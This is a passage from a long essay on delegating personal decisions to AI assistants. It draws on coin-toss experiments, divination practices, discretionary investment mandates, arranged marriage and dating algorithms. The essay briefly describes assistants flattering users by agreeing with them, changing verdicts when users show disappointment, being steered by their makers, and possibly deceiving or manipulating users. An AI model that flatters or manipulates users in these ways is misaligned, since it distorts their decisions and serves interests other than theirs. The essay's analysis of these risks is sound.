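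In January 2013 Levitt opened a website and advertised it mainly to followers of Freakonomics, his popular economics podcast and blog. Visitors picked a question, rated their happiness and estimated how likely they were to make the change. The site then tossed a simulated coin and, depending on the result, urged them either to make the change within two months or to leave things as they were for at least that long. Over about a year, people made 22,511 usable tosses, including 2,186 about quitting a job and 1,686 about a break-up. Levitt surveyed them two and six months later. About 30% had also named a friend or relative he could ask.

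At two months, 63% of those who replied had done what the coin said. Half would have done so by chance, so the coin influenced far fewer than 63% of the decisions. On questions that outside raters considered important, only 56% had followed the coin. People whose coin favoured an important change were 11 percentage points more likely to make it than people whose coin did not, so the coin swayed roughly one important decision in nine. The gap was 17 points for break-ups, 6 for quitting a job and almost nothing for moving house.

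Intending to obey the coin made a difference, but less than Maya might expect. Across all the questions, the coin shifted behaviour by 34 points among people who had said they would probably follow it, and by 10 points among those who had said they probably wouldn't. So even in the first group, most people did what they would have done anyway. The UK chatbot trial has no comparable baseline for its high-stakes advice.

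### From the toss to the effect of changing

Six months after an important decision, people who had made the change were about one point happier on a ten-point scale than people who had not. (The article also calls it a seven-point scale, but some of the averages are above 7.) They might have been happier anyway, so Levitt compared everyone who got heads, which usually stood for change, with everyone who got tails. Chance alone had created these two groups. If the toss affected happiness only by leading some people to change, then

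effect of changing = (happiness after heads − happiness after tails) ÷ (share who changed after heads − share who changed after tails)

Economists call a random push like this coin flip an instrumental variable. For important decisions, the share of people who had made the change at six months was 11.2 percentage points higher in the heads group than in the tails group. Levitt estimated that making the change raised happiness by an average of 2.15 points among the people the coin swayed. This implies that the heads group was about 0.24 points happier than the tails group, since 0.112 times 2.15 is about 0.24.

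| Decision | Extra share who changed after heads, six months | Effect on happiness, two months | Effect on happiness, six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| All important decisions | 11 points | 0.6 (±1.0) | 2.2 (±1.3) |
| Quitting a job | 7 points | 0.9 (±3.5) | 5.2 (±4.5) |
| Ending a relationship | 16 points | 0.6 (±1.6) | 2.7 (±2.5) |
| Less important decisions | 30 points | −0.1 (±0.2) | −0.1 (±0.4) |

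The margins are approximate 95% ranges from Levitt's standard errors. At two months there was no clear effect on happiness, although people who had made a change because of the coin were already more likely to think they had decided correctly. At six months the effect on happiness was large for important decisions. The estimated five-point gain from quitting a job is hard to believe, since it would take someone from misery to contentment, and the range includes gains of less than one point.

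Dividing by 0.16 also magnifies any error. Suppose some people had a long-postponed talk with their partner because the coin came up "leave", then stayed and were happier. If such talks raised the heads group's average by only 0.1 points, the estimated benefit of leaving would rise by about 0.6 points.

Many people never answered the later surveys, and those who did might have replied in ways that made them look good. Levitt checked their answers against the friends' reports. At two months, people with a friend's report said they had obeyed the coin in 61% of important decisions, while the friends put it at 57%. He estimated that people who had obeyed were more likely to reply, which could account for 20% to 30% of the coin's apparent influence on these decisions. He found no sign that happy people replied more often after heads than after tails, a pattern that would have been a bigger problem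 for his happiness results. There were too few friends' reports to test those results directly.

The participants were also mostly young, male and highly educated, and they were willing to let a coin influence their lives. The results provide no evidence about people who are settled in a job or marriage.

Levitt recommends choosing change whenever you can't decide, according to *Study finds people are more satisfied after quitting the status quo* (2020), a press release from his publisher. For Maya, that would mean taking the job and perhaps losing Owen. Owen's happiness matters too, but the surveys measured only that of the person who tossed the coin. The study is also poor evidence for delegation. The benefit came from changing, and the coin came up for staying half the time, so on Levitt's figures people would have done better to ignore the coin and change.

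### The Zande poison oracle

The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard studied the Azande of central Africa in the late 1920s and described their oracles in *Witchcraft, Oracles and Magic Among the Azande* (1937). The Azande consulted *benge*, a strychnine-like poison made from the root of a creeper, about marriage, illness, journeys and where to live. A photograph in the Pitt Rivers Museum's *Consulting the Zande benge oracle* shows an operator pouring *benge* into a chicken's beak while the questioner speaks to the poison.

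The questioner might ask the poison to kill the chicken if a proposed marriage would end badly. As a check, the questioner then reversed the question and gave the poison to a second chicken. The verdict stood only if one bird died and the other lived. If each bird had an even chance of dying, half of all consultations would have produced no verdict.

Men held these sessions away from their homes for secrecy, and women generally had no part in them. Someone who disliked a verdict could appeal. According to *Spiders In and Out of Court*, the final appeal was to the king's oracle, which used the same poison and technique, so the king's rank settled the matter rather than a better test. When a prediction failed, the Azande could blame stale poison, a broken taboo or witchcraft, and their faith in the oracle survived.

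Evans-Pritchard kept a supply of the poison the Azande used as an oracle, followed its results in running his own household, and found this as satisfactory as any other way he knew. This is one visitor's impression, but it suggests that many household decisions matter too little to justify the time people spend on them.

### The Moravian marriage lot

The Moravians, a German Protestant church with settlements on both sides of the Atlantic, believed that Christ answered them through drawing lots. Their eighteenth-century leader, Count Zinzendorf, trusted "an innocent little piece of paper" more than his own feelings, according to *Serving Two Masters*, a history of the church.

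They always put marriage to the lot. *Interchangeable Bodies* (Douma-Kaelin, 2021) explains that both men and women could tell the leaders they wished to marry, and a man could suggest a particular woman. The leaders prayed and drew a slip marked "yes" or "no", or a blank one, which meant "not now". In other church business, a blank could mean that the leaders had worded the question badly. They would then propose a meaning for the blank and draw again to check whether they were right.

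Either person could still turn down a match if the lot came up "yes", but after a "no" the couple had to give each other up or leave the church.

Members objected more and more as the century went on. One count left in 1787 because he didn't believe in the lot and wanted to get to know a woman before marrying her. Gottlieb Schober, a merchant in North Carolina, called it "a card game and the work of man" after a draw confirmed his removal from office. The leaders gradually restricted the use of the lot, and they approved several of the earlier restrictions by drawing lots. By 1801 they would no longer cast lots about couples who had already fallen in love, and in 1818 pressure from the American congregations ended the marriage lot for everyone except church officials.

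### Burnt bones and caribou

The Innu of Quebec and Labrador, whom older writers call the Montagnais and Naskapi, used divination when caribou were scarce. *Magic, Innovation and Decision Making* (Barrett and Doughty, 1999) describes how they slowly heated the shoulder blade of an animal they had eaten until it cracked. Hunters could read the marks as a map of where to go. The sociologist Omar Khayyam Moore argued in 1957 that the ritual worked because the cracks were more or less random. Hunters left to their own judgement tend to return to places where they have succeeded before, which the caribou may learn to avoid, and following the cracks would break this pattern.

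The idea is ingenious, but Moore did not compare the catches of hunters who used bones with those of hunters who didn't. Vollweiler and Sanchez questioned it in *Divination* (1983), noting that textbooks had repeated it widely. The cracks were not always read as directions. A museum record, the Reciprocal Research Network's *shoulder blade*, describes three burnt blades that someone read for the anthropologist Frank Speck. The reader found approaching trouble in one, better fortune after bad luck in another and good luck in the third. A reader with that much freedom could easily bring his own judgement into the answer.

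It is also unclear who could overrule a reading. The Jesuit missionary Le Jeune wrote in 1642 that there was no formal power in these bands, so a hunter who distrusted the bone could presumably go elsewhere, at the risk of hunting alone.

### Ending deliberation

When options are nearly equal, thinking longer can do more harm than good. The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster built much of his case for lotteries on this point in *Solomonic Judgements* (1989). He argued that in custody disputes between two fit parents, a court often can't tell which home would be better for the child, and the long fight to find out may hurt the child more than the wrong choice would. Tossing a coin would avoid that fight. Elster thought people resist such methods because they would rather rely on a bad reason than admit that reasoning can't settle the question.

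A coin flip can also lead people to stop looking for information, even if they don't follow the result. In *Toss and Turn or Toss and Stop?* (2019), Douneva, Jaffé and Greifeneder found that seeing a coin's suggestion reduced people's wish for more information before they decided.

Maya's two options may be hard to compare rather than equally good. If they were exactly equal, an extra £500 a year should make her prefer the new job. If it doesn't, she is unsure how to weigh Owen against her career, and flipping a coin would end her deliberation without resolving that uncertainty. More thought might still help her, so Elster's argument for flipping a coin is stronger when the choice is between two similar flats.

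An assistant is worse than a coin at showing that reasons can't settle a decision. Cheng and colleagues note that language models seldom ask clarifying questions and tend to fill in missing details and commit to an answer. A model chooses its words partly at random, but its training and the wording of the question set the odds. If Maya asks twice, she may get opposite answers, each with plausible reasons, and she can't tell whether the first was well founded or arbitrary. She could have the assistant run a random-number program, but a coin would serve the same purpose.

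An assistant's constant availability makes it harder to stop asking. The Azande had to find more poison and more chickens each time they wanted to consult their oracle again. Coins are easy to toss again, and 56% of Levitt's participants opted for the best of three. But by the tenth toss people are obviously trying to get the answer they want, whereas a tenth conversation with an assistant still looks like careful thought. Cheng and colleagues worry that a model that will discuss an unanswerable question indefinitely will encourage people to brood.

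### Sharing the burden and blocking manipulation

Levitt suggests that some of his participants followed the coin toss to avoid regret. Moravians found a similar but more communal relief in drawing lots. One member told a church assembly in 1789 that the lot had been a great comfort to those who married, and a couple who later struggled could believe that Christ and the whole congregation had supported their marriage.

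Martin Luther, whose defence of lots Zinzendorf reprinted, held that a lot was valid only if everyone concerned had agreed beforehand to accept the result. Owen has not agreed to accept what Maya's assistant decides. If he and Maya agreed to toss a coin over whether to move, he might hate the result but could hardly call the method unfair. He has good reason to complain about an order from a program that was given only Maya's side.

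Flattery and argument can't influence a fair coin flip. In 1659 the English minister Richard Baxter recommended choosing members of Parliament by lot from an elected shortlist, partly because factions couldn't rig the final choice and losers would have less reason for ill will. But whoever chooses the shortlist or words the question can still influence the result. Moravian leaders sometimes drew lots with only a "yes" and a blank, or only a "no" and a blank, and one member warned in 1769 that people could reword the question and redraw until they got the answer they wanted. A blank comes up half the time with two slips, but only a third of the time when "yes", "no" and a blank are all included. The assembly therefore ruled that most draws should use all three.

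Maya can manipulate her assistant in the same way without meaning to, by asking again after a quarrel or describing Owen less kindly. She has less need to, because the model already tends to agree with her. Her hopes don't affect a coin flip, but a model's answer may reinforce the preference she brought to it, as Cheng and colleagues point out. The company that built the assistant can also influence its verdicts, whereas no one can influence how a fair coin lands.

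If Moore was right about the caribou, random choices also help when everyone would otherwise go to the same place. If a thousand pharmacists each tossed a coin about moving to the same city, about half would go, but if they all asked the same assistant, nearly all might. If they did, salaries there would fall and rents would rise. Cheng and colleagues raise the concern more generally that many people relying on the same few systems would make similar choices.

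### Finding out what one already wants

Many people toss a coin without meaning to follow the result. They watch for relief or disappointment when it lands, and take that as a sign of what they wanted. Cheng and colleagues cite research in which people's emotional reactions to a toss reflected their existing preferences. In *Catalyzing Decisions* (2019), Jaffé, Reutner and Greifeneder reported that a toss also strengthens people's feelings about a decision, which could make a faint preference easier to notice.

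A strong reaction doesn't always reveal a preference, though. People often dislike losing an option just because they are losing it. If Maya's heart sinks when the coin lands on "leave Owen", she can imagine that it had landed on "stay". If her heart sinks then too, she has learned that she dreads giving up either life. Her reaction in the moment may also reflect dread of next week's painful conversation more than how she feels about the next ten years.

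The Moravians noticed that people can reveal a preference even before the lot is drawn. Bishop Spangenberg, who led the church after Zinzendorf, complained in 1769 that many members were glad to consult the lot when they had no wish either way, but preferred not to when they feared it might go against them. If Maya happily gives the assistant her budget but keeps putting off the question about Owen, her reluctance suggests that she already has a preference about him.

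An assistant's verdict could provoke a useful reaction too, but its reasons make that reaction harder to interpret. When a coin lands on "leave", Maya has no argument to answer, so whatever she feels is about leaving. When the assistant tells her to leave and explains why, the explanation may hurt her, or persuade her out of her disappointment before she notices it. If she tells the assistant she is disappointed, it may change its verdict to suit her. She would learn more by asking for a one-word verdict and closing the conversation before the assistant could explain, though if she then acted on what she felt, she would be making the decision herself.

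## The discretionary investment account and fiduciary duty

Investors who open a discretionary account let a manager buy and sell for them without asking first. They hand over hundreds of decisions, whereas a patient who asks her doctor to decide usually hands over only one. The agreement behind the account, called a discretionary mandate, is probably the closest thing in ordinary commerce to the orders Maya wants, and regulators have specified in some detail what it must contain.

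### From the first questionnaire to the last statement

Ruth, a hypothetical schoolteacher in Ohio, is sixty-one and has $200,000 in savings that she would rather not think about. She takes the money to a firm that is both a broker, which carries out trades, and an investment adviser. American law treats an adviser as a fiduciary, someone who must use delegated power with care and loyalty for another's benefit.

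The firm has to begin with questions. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) explains in its *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019) that an adviser must reasonably understand the client's goals. With a customer like Ruth, that means asking at least about her finances, goals and investment experience. A full financial plan would also need her debts, taxes, insurance and marital status. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) sets similar requirements in *COBS 9A.2 Assessing suitability*, under which a firm must also find out how much risk the client will tolerate and what losses she could bear. If the firm can't get the answers it needs, it must not recommend investments to her.

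Ruth then gives her authority in writing. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees American brokers. Its rule *3260. Discretionary Accounts* requires her to name the individuals who may trade for her and the firm to accept the account in writing. An electronic signature has been enough since May 2019, according to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 19-13* (2019). A broker doesn't need this authority just to choose the time and price for an order Ruth has already given, but permission to do that normally expires at the end of the day.

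The mandate also sets aims and limits. Ruth wants to draw $700 a month once she retires, so hers might require the manager to keep shares below 60% of the total, put no more than 5% into any one company and avoid borrowing. In the UK, a manager who suggested relaxing one of these limits would have to check that the change suited her, as he would when recommending an investment.

From then on the manager trades without calling her, but under supervision. FINRA requires someone at the firm to approve each discretionary order promptly and to review the accounts often for trading that is excessive given the customer's resources. A broker who earns commission has a reason to trade too much. The FCA says that a series of trades can be unsuitable even when each one seems suitable on its own, and that a firm switching a client's investments must be able to show that the benefits exceed the costs.

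Ruth learns what happened in her account from reports. Under the UK version of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565* (2016), an ordinary client normally gets a statement at least every three months, showing the value of her holdings, the fees, and a comparison with any benchmark she and the firm have agreed. The firm can skip the statement if she has online access and the firm has evidence that she looked at a valuation that quarter.

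EU law also requires a firm to tell the client when her portfolio has fallen 10% since the start of the reporting period, and again at each further 10%, according to ESMA (2016), the EU's securities regulator. On Ruth's savings, that would mean notices at $180,000 and $160,000. The firm and client aren't allowed to agree on a higher threshold (ESMA, 2017). The Dutch regulator, the AFM, lists the duty in *Client reports*, but the UK dropped it for most firms in January 2023, and the FCA's *Handbook Notice 134* (2025) removes it for a remaining group. The notices may frighten people into selling at the bottom, but without them a client who never opens her statements might learn of heavy losses very late.

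The firm also has to keep its information about Ruth up to date. The SEC says the firm may have to ask its questions again if it knows that she has retired or divorced. An adviser who sells a single plan for a single fee usually has no such continuing duty.

Ruth can end the mandate by telling the firm to stop. Her contract may require notice, and she may owe tax if she sells, but she can usually have the holdings transferred or sold fairly quickly.

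### Care, loyalty and what Ruth cannot waive

The duty of care requires the adviser to investigate an investment before recommending it, have good reason to think it serves Ruth's aims, and monitor the account as often as their arrangement calls for. He needn't choose the cheapest product. He can break the law through carelessness alone, because regulators don't have to prove intent under one of the main provisions they use to enforce his duties.

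The duty of loyalty forbids Ruth's adviser to put his own interests ahead of hers. The SEC cites a case in which it accused an adviser of placing trades through a shared account, then keeping the profitable ones and giving his clients the losing ones. Most conflicts are less crude, such as when one product pays the adviser more than rival products do. Ruth's adviser must either remove a conflict like this or explain it fully enough for her to give informed consent. Even after she consents, he must still act in her best interest.

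Ruth can shape these duties by agreement, for example by restricting the manager to bonds or having him review the account quarterly. But she can't release him from being a fiduciary or sign a blanket waiver of all his conflicts, even if she is a sophisticated investor. The U.S. Code's *§ 80b–15. Validity of contracts* voids any term that binds a person to waive compliance with the law on advisers.

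The SEC explains why by quoting the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a standard summary of the American law on people who act for others. A sweeping release may not reflect an informed judgement, because it exposes the client to abuses she could not foresee when she signed, whereas she can see the risk when she consents to a particular transaction. The objection to sweeping releases also applies to Maya's message, which accepted every order in advance.

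### Why the law allows the handover

Ruth may never choose an investment again, but few people would say she has given up her freedom. Four features of her mandate largely explain why.

A discretionary account has a limited purpose, so a manager with power over a client's savings gets no say in whether she retires to Florida. She can roughly measure the result by comparing her account with what a cheap index fund would have earned. Luck makes the comparison less reliable, and a good manager can trail the market for years, but a large or lasting failure will show. The firm is liable, has money to pay compensation and can lose its licence, and the client can easily leave.

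Two of these protections depend on a third, the measurable result. A court can award Ruth damages only if somebody can work out what she lost, and her freedom to leave is of little use if she can't tell that the account is doing badly.

### A mandate for Maya's spending

Maya's overdraft suits this model well. She knows what she wants, her bank records whether she is getting it, and household bills were the easy case under the cost rule for delegation. Suppose that after rent and her share of the bills with Owen she has £1,400 a month. Her mandate might look like this:

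| Term | What Maya writes |
|---|---|
| Aim | End each month with every bill paid and the account above zero; save £600 in six months |
| Money covered | £1,400 a month in a separate account, with no overdraft and no link to her savings or to Owen's money |
| May do without asking | Pay regular bills, set weekly limits, cancel subscriptions she hasn't used for three months, switch suppliers if the saving exceeds any exit fee |
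| Must ask first | Any purchase over £80; any contract longer than a year |
| May not do | Borrow, invest, or cut what she spends on her health and on seeing friends |
| Reports | Every Sunday, what it spent and why; every three months, a comparison with the three months before she started, and any payment its maker received from a seller |
| Stop rule | A warning when spending runs £140 ahead of plan (10% of the month's money); at £280, no spending except regular bills |
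| End | Authority lapses after six months, or after two unopened reports, unless she renews it; she can cancel at any time and keep a readable copy of the budget |

Halfway through a month, when the plan allows £700, the stop rule would halt spending at £980 and leave Maya £420 for the rest of the month. The bank should enforce the rule, because an assistant that has miscounted may not detect that it has reached the limit. The term about unopened reports is based on the UK rule on evidence that a client has looked. It also lets Maya leave the arrangement without doing anything, which may help someone who finds deciding hard.

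The aim also needs protecting, because an assistant could keep the account above zero by putting off the dentist and never letting Maya buy a train ticket to see anyone. The table protects health and friends for this reason, and Maya will probably find other things she forgot to list.

Existing products don't quite offer this. With ChatGPT Wallet, for instance, Maya would have to approve payments all week, which is safer than her mandate but more work.

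Maya can't make her delegate liable by writing it into the table. Ruth's firm accepted her account in writing, but the company behind Maya's assistant has made no such commitment. The rules on investment advice don't cover a grocery budget, though they do cover software that invests. Under an FCA rule dated October 2025, a firm that gives investment advice or manages portfolios through an automated system remains responsible for whether the result suits the client. The SEC likewise applies the full fiduciary duty to "robo-advisers", automated services that invest people's savings. So if a program chose Ruth's shares, a firm would be responsible, but if a program picks Maya a bad electricity contract, she may have only ordinary consumer law to rely on. Her mandate has to limit what she can lose, because she may not be able to recover it.

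### How good chatbots are with money

About half of the people surveyed for *AI Financial Advice* (2026) had used AI for financial advice. The study comes unusually close to modelling obedience to that advice. According to Vereckey's *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, the economist Taha Choukhmane and his colleagues had 1,000 adults write their own requests for advice on spending and investing, which they put to GPT-5.2, GPT-5.6 or Gemini 3 Flash. They then simulated the outcomes for people who kept asking for advice from age 22 to 89 and followed it every time.

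The simulated people did rather well. The models recommended saving while working, holding diversified funds and reducing shareholdings after 45, and nearly everyone over 30 built up sizeable savings. The advice was worse when circumstances changed. People who lost their jobs were told to cut spending too sharply, even if they had savings, and the models let portfolios drift from their intended mix of investments. If Maya took the new job and lost it, her assistant might well cause her unnecessary hardship by advising her to cut spending more than her finances required.

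One typical user asked only where to invest $50 and then $25 a month. The models did better when the researchers supplied age, income, savings and job status, along with assumptions about the economy, though they still rebalanced too little. Ruth's firm has to gather much of this information before it acts, while a chatbot will usually answer without it.

Following the advice left women with about $50,000 (4%) less than men at age 60. It left people who had never used AI for financial advice with almost $100,000 less than those who had. About two thirds of the gap between men and women came from how they wrote their requests. The rest appeared when the researchers labelled the same request as coming from a woman. Some of that could be sensible, since women live longer on average, but users got no explanation for it.

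The models are also very sensitive to the standard suitability question about risk tolerance. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) changed only a household's answer to that question. Among households whose answer changed, the recommended share of stocks moved by 24 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model. For Ruth, that would mean moving between $48,000 and $70,000 because she felt bolder on one day than on another. Some change is appropriate, since the question is meant to affect the advice, but a human adviser could ask her what had changed.

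Reports of losses are harder to interpret. PBS News' *When managing your money* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults in which 19% said they had lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice. The survey came from Pearl.com, a professional services platform with an interest in the answer. We also can't conclude much from the figure without knowing how many people gained, or how many lost money on a human's advice.

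The evidence gives Maya some reason to trust an assistant with a budget that has a floor and a stop rule. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the long-run results come from simulated lives, and real people would not obey as consistently as simulated ones.

### Making the assistant's company loyal

Maya's mandate would be safer if the assistant's maker owed her the same duties that Ruth's firm owes Ruth. In an early proposal of this kind, the American legal scholar Jack Balkin argued that companies holding people's data should be "information fiduciaries", with duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty like those of doctors and lawyers. Khan and Pozen explain his idea and then criticise it in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*.

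More recent work extends fiduciary duty to AI assistants. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) would place the duties on developers, who could not let their interest in engagement, retention or revenue drive design choices at the expense of users' welfare. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) compares a conversational agent to a physician, who could take advantage of knowing things the patient doesn't.

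Other writers start from the law on human agents. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that an agent's authority includes steps it reasonably understands to be necessary, even if nobody spelled them out. "Sort out my budget" presumably covers paying the gas bill, but less clearly covers cancelling Maya's gym membership. A human agent who exceeds that authority becomes liable. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) finds that computer science's theory of agents lacks duties of loyalty, and argues that computer scientists should build them into their systems. But software has no money of its own to pay damages, so a duty that fell only on the program would do little for Maya. Disloyalty can still harm her, since AI agents can deceive and manipulate their users, as *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out.

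Loyalty would matter in product recommendations. In Choukhmane's study, Vanguard's investment products appeared in 6% of the models' answers and iShares' in 3.4%, although fewer than 0.4% of requests had mentioned either company. Nothing suggests that anyone paid for this, and both are well known for cheap funds, but being recommended is plainly worth money. An adviser who was paid to recommend a fund would have to tell Ruth, and a duty of loyalty would give Maya the same protection.

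The best-known objection is that the company already owes loyalty to its shareholders. Khan and Pozen argue that fiduciary duties to users would solve only a small part of the trouble with online platforms, and only by "undercutting directors' duties to shareholders", undermining the principles of fiduciary law, or both. Much of the dispute concerns the company law of Delaware, where many large American firms are incorporated. If a feature that keeps Maya talking until midnight is bad for her but good for profits, a director seems unable to serve both her and the shareholders. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, critics also doubt that firms would act against their own interests.

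*A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021) argues that a company can owe a fiduciary duty to its customers despite its directors' duty to shareholders. BlackRock's directors, for example, owe loyalty to its shareholders, yet the firm often acts as a fiduciary for the clients whose money it manages. Directors can pursue profit within the law, and a duty to customers would be part of that law.

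This seems a good answer to the legal objection but a weaker one to the commercial worry behind it. A manager who charges a percentage of the account earns more when Ruth's savings grow, so their interests partly coincide. If an assistant's maker earns more the longer people use it, the company gains when Maya can't manage alone. A duty of loyalty could forbid the company to exploit her dependence, but Maya would have to prove that it had done so, and it is hard to trace a language model's habit back to a decision someone made for money.

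### A mandate for the job and for Owen

Even if the company accepted full fiduciary duties, Maya would get stuck writing a second mandate to cover her job and her relationship, for the same reason that the cost rule couldn't settle her career. She could measure her salary or her time with Owen, but she hasn't decided which should count for more. A satisfaction score wouldn't settle it either, since she might come to rate either life highly.

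Ruth's aims may be unstable too, since people give different answers about risk on different days. But once she and the firm have put one answer in writing, the manager still has a great deal of work to do, and a court can judge that work against the answer. Most of Maya's decision is settling the aim, so by the time she can write "Owen matters more to me than this job", she has very little left to delegate.

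The other terms also fail for Maya. She has no equivalent of an index fund to compare her life without Owen to, and she can't limit her exposure by leaving him partially. A stop rule works for Ruth because she can sell at $180,000 and keep most of her money. But by the time Maya's happiness had fallen 10%, Owen might have moved out, and he could refuse to come back. If she sued, a court could put a figure on lost salary but would struggle to put one on five years with him.

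The suitability rules would probably stop a careful firm before it got that far. The FCA doesn't let a firm rely on information it ought to know is manifestly incomplete, such as the assistant's one-sided record of Owen. The same rules require a firm that recommends a package of products to make sure the whole package suits the client. Maya's job, home, budget and relationship affect one another at least as much as products in a package do, and no questionnaire exists to assess whether they suit her as a whole.

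The SEC describes a fiduciary as someone who must adopt the client's goals. Maya has no goal for the assistant to adopt, so even a loyal assistant with no conflict of interest would have to choose one for her.

She could still delegate parts of the work. Under a sensible mandate, the assistant might find hospital posts within an hour of home that pay at least £4,000 more than her present one, fill in the forms and arrange the interviews, but stop before accepting an offer. The search might turn up a job that spares her the choice. She could also have the assistant keep Thursday evenings free so that she and Owen can talk.

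## Families, matchmakers and dating algorithms

Parents in many societies have long chosen their children's spouses, and dating companies now sell software that picks people for its users to meet.

### From introduction to compulsion

In an arranged marriage, someone other than the couple, usually their parents, chooses the spouses. The term covers practices that differ widely in how freely the couple can refuse. Some parents introduce their daughter to a man whose family they like, and after meeting him several times she is free to turn him down. Others let her refuse in principle, but she meets him only once, with both families in the room. In harsher cases, she would lose her home if she refused, or relatives threaten her until she gives in.

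Parents who propose a husband but let their daughter refuse have taken over much less of the decision than parents who also make the choice. The law mostly concerns whether she can refuse, not who found the husband. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) permits marriage only with the "free and full consent" of both people. Families can take that consent away without violence, for example by controlling a daughter's money or threatening her immigration status. In 1982 the English Court of Appeal annulled the marriage of a nineteen-year-old whose parents had told her to marry a man she had never met or leave home. The court asked whether the pressure had destroyed the reality of her consent. That test is hard to apply in some cases, because most parents who care about a match put some pressure on their children.

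The ethical line is the same. A forced marriage wrongs the person forced into it even if it turns out happily, because marriage gives someone else claims on her home, her body and her future that only she can grant.

If Maya married someone on the assistant's orders, the law would treat her as consenting, because nobody will punish her for refusing. Her request sounds like the harsh end of the range because she has tried to give up her veto. But the consent that counts is the one she gives to a particular person at the wedding, and her message to the assistant could not give it in advance.

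### Which marriages are happier

Studies comparing arranged and self-chosen marriages disagree. Regan, Lakhanpal and Anguiano (2012), in *Relationship outcomes in Indian-American love-based and arranged marriages*, surveyed 58 Indians living in the United States, 28 in arranged marriages and 30 in love-based ones. Both groups reported high satisfaction, commitment and love, and the researchers were surprised to find no difference between them. The participants lived in a large city and their marriages had lasted ten years on average, according to Cal State L.A.'s *When it comes to love, arranged marriages rate the same* (2012).

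Xu Xiaohe and Martin Whyte reached a different result in the Chinese city of Chengdu. In 1990 they reported that wives in love matches were more satisfied than wives in arranged marriages, based on a 1987 survey that Whyte describes in *Confronting puzzles in understanding Chinese family change*. The comparison did not include husbands. Hedrih (2025) reports in *Marriages are happier when partners find each other without intermediaries, study suggests* that, in more recent Chinese data from 2010 to 2020, people who had met their spouse on their own were also more satisfied than those who had relied on introductions, and people introduced by family were less satisfied than those introduced by friends.

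Elsewhere the results are just as mixed. *How Love Emerges in Arranged Marriages* (Epstein, Pandit and Thakar, 2013) cites studies of Arabs in Israel, people of Indian descent in South Africa and couples in Turkey that also suggest an advantage for love marriages. A study of Orthodox Jews in the United States found no difference, and in Japan arranged couples had higher combined satisfaction. Mirsky reports in *Arranged Marriages Can Be Real Love Connection* that Robert Epstein has argued that arranged marriages can surpass love matches in long-term contentment, but his own review contains at least as much evidence against this.

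Some of the disagreement probably comes from who ends up in each kind of marriage. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people who marry for love in some of these countries tend to be richer, which could make them happier however they met. Divorce may also distort the comparison. If couples who chose each other find it easier to separate, the unhappy ones drop out of the surveys, and those who remain look more content.

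The categories are also crude. *Mate selection in China* objects that simply dividing marriages into arranged marriages and love matches leaves out go-betweens and the bargaining among parents, couples and others during the search. A woman who picked one of five men her aunt suggested could fall into either group. Small samples can hide real differences. If the two kinds of marriage differed by half a standard deviation, which psychologists usually call a medium-sized difference, a study with 58 people would miss it about half the time.

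So nobody has shown that leaving the search to others makes marriages much better or much worse, at least where the spouses can refuse. That is only weak encouragement for Maya, because parents have known their child for decades, can ask about the other family and will have to live with the son-in-law. None of this is true of her assistant.

### Predicting attraction before people meet

An algorithm might make up for this if it could predict from two people's answers that they would suit each other. Joel, Eastwick and Finkel tested whether one could in *Is Romantic Desire Predictable?* (2017). In the study, 350 students filled in a half-hour questionnaire on their personality, values, wellbeing, looks and what they wanted in a partner. A week or two later, each student went on about twelve four-minute dates and rated their romantic desire for each person they met on a nine-point scale.

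The researchers split every rating into three parts. Suppose the average rating is 5. Anna gives her dates an average of 6, so she is one point keener than most people. Ben's dates give him an average of 4, so he is one point less popular. Those facts alone suggest that Anna will rate Ben at 5. If she rates him at 8, then

Anna's particular desire for Ben = 8 − 5 (overall average) − 1 (her keenness) + 1 (his unpopularity) = 3

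People pay a matchmaking service mainly to predict this last quantity, not to learn that Ben is unpopular or that Anna likes nearly everyone.

The model was a random forest, which builds thousands of decision trees from random portions of the data and averages their predictions. It received more than 100 measures for each person and could detect combinations, such as extraverts appealing only to people who say they want an extravert. The table shows how much of the variation in each part of the ratings the model explained.

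| What the model predicted | From answers given before the event | From answers given after each date |
|---|---|---|
| How much someone desires dates in general | 5% to 18% | 72% to 83% |
| How much dates desire that person | 18% to 27% | 92% to 94% |
| Someone's particular desire for one date | −5% to 1% | 16% to 29% |

(The paper's abstract gives lower minimums of 4% and 7% for the first two figures in the middle column.) A negative percentage means the model did worse than guessing the same average for every pair. The model predicted to some extent who was choosy and who was popular, partly because people who called themselves attractive got higher ratings. It could not predict who would particularly like whom, even though this was the largest of the three parts.

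The last column shows that particular desire is not purely random. Once two people had met, their impressions of the date predicted it fairly well, and a feeling of chemistry was the best predictor. Those figures make the model look better than it is, since someone who has just reported chemistry is likely to report desire as well. As a better check, the researchers created artificial data in which desire did depend on combinations of the two people's traits, and the same method found those combinations.

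The students were all about twenty and attended the events on their own campus, so the study can't show that matching on age or religion is useless. A much larger study might also find many tiny effects that this one missed. The study measured attraction after four minutes, not how well couples fared after ten years of marriage. Joel and colleagues knew of no study that had measured people before they met and followed them until they were an established couple.

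Later work suggests that the first meeting provides much of the missing information. *Initial impressions of compatibility and mate value predict later dating* (Baxter, Maxwell and colleagues, 2022) combined three speed-dating studies with follow-ups. People who had particularly liked a date were more likely to get in touch, spend time together and stay interested. The date's general popularity predicted most of these outcomes somewhat better, but particular liking better predicted whether the two people kept seeing or writing to each other.

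Language models have not clearly improved on older methods. Shang, Yan and Liu (2025), in *Love First, Know Later*, had a model play both people on a simulated date and a model rate how well it went. Given one real match and one failed pair from a speed-dating dataset, their system would rank the match higher about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing and 61% for a standard statistical method. Some of this small advantage over chance may come from identifying popular people, who get more matches with everyone.

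### Predicting how a couple will do

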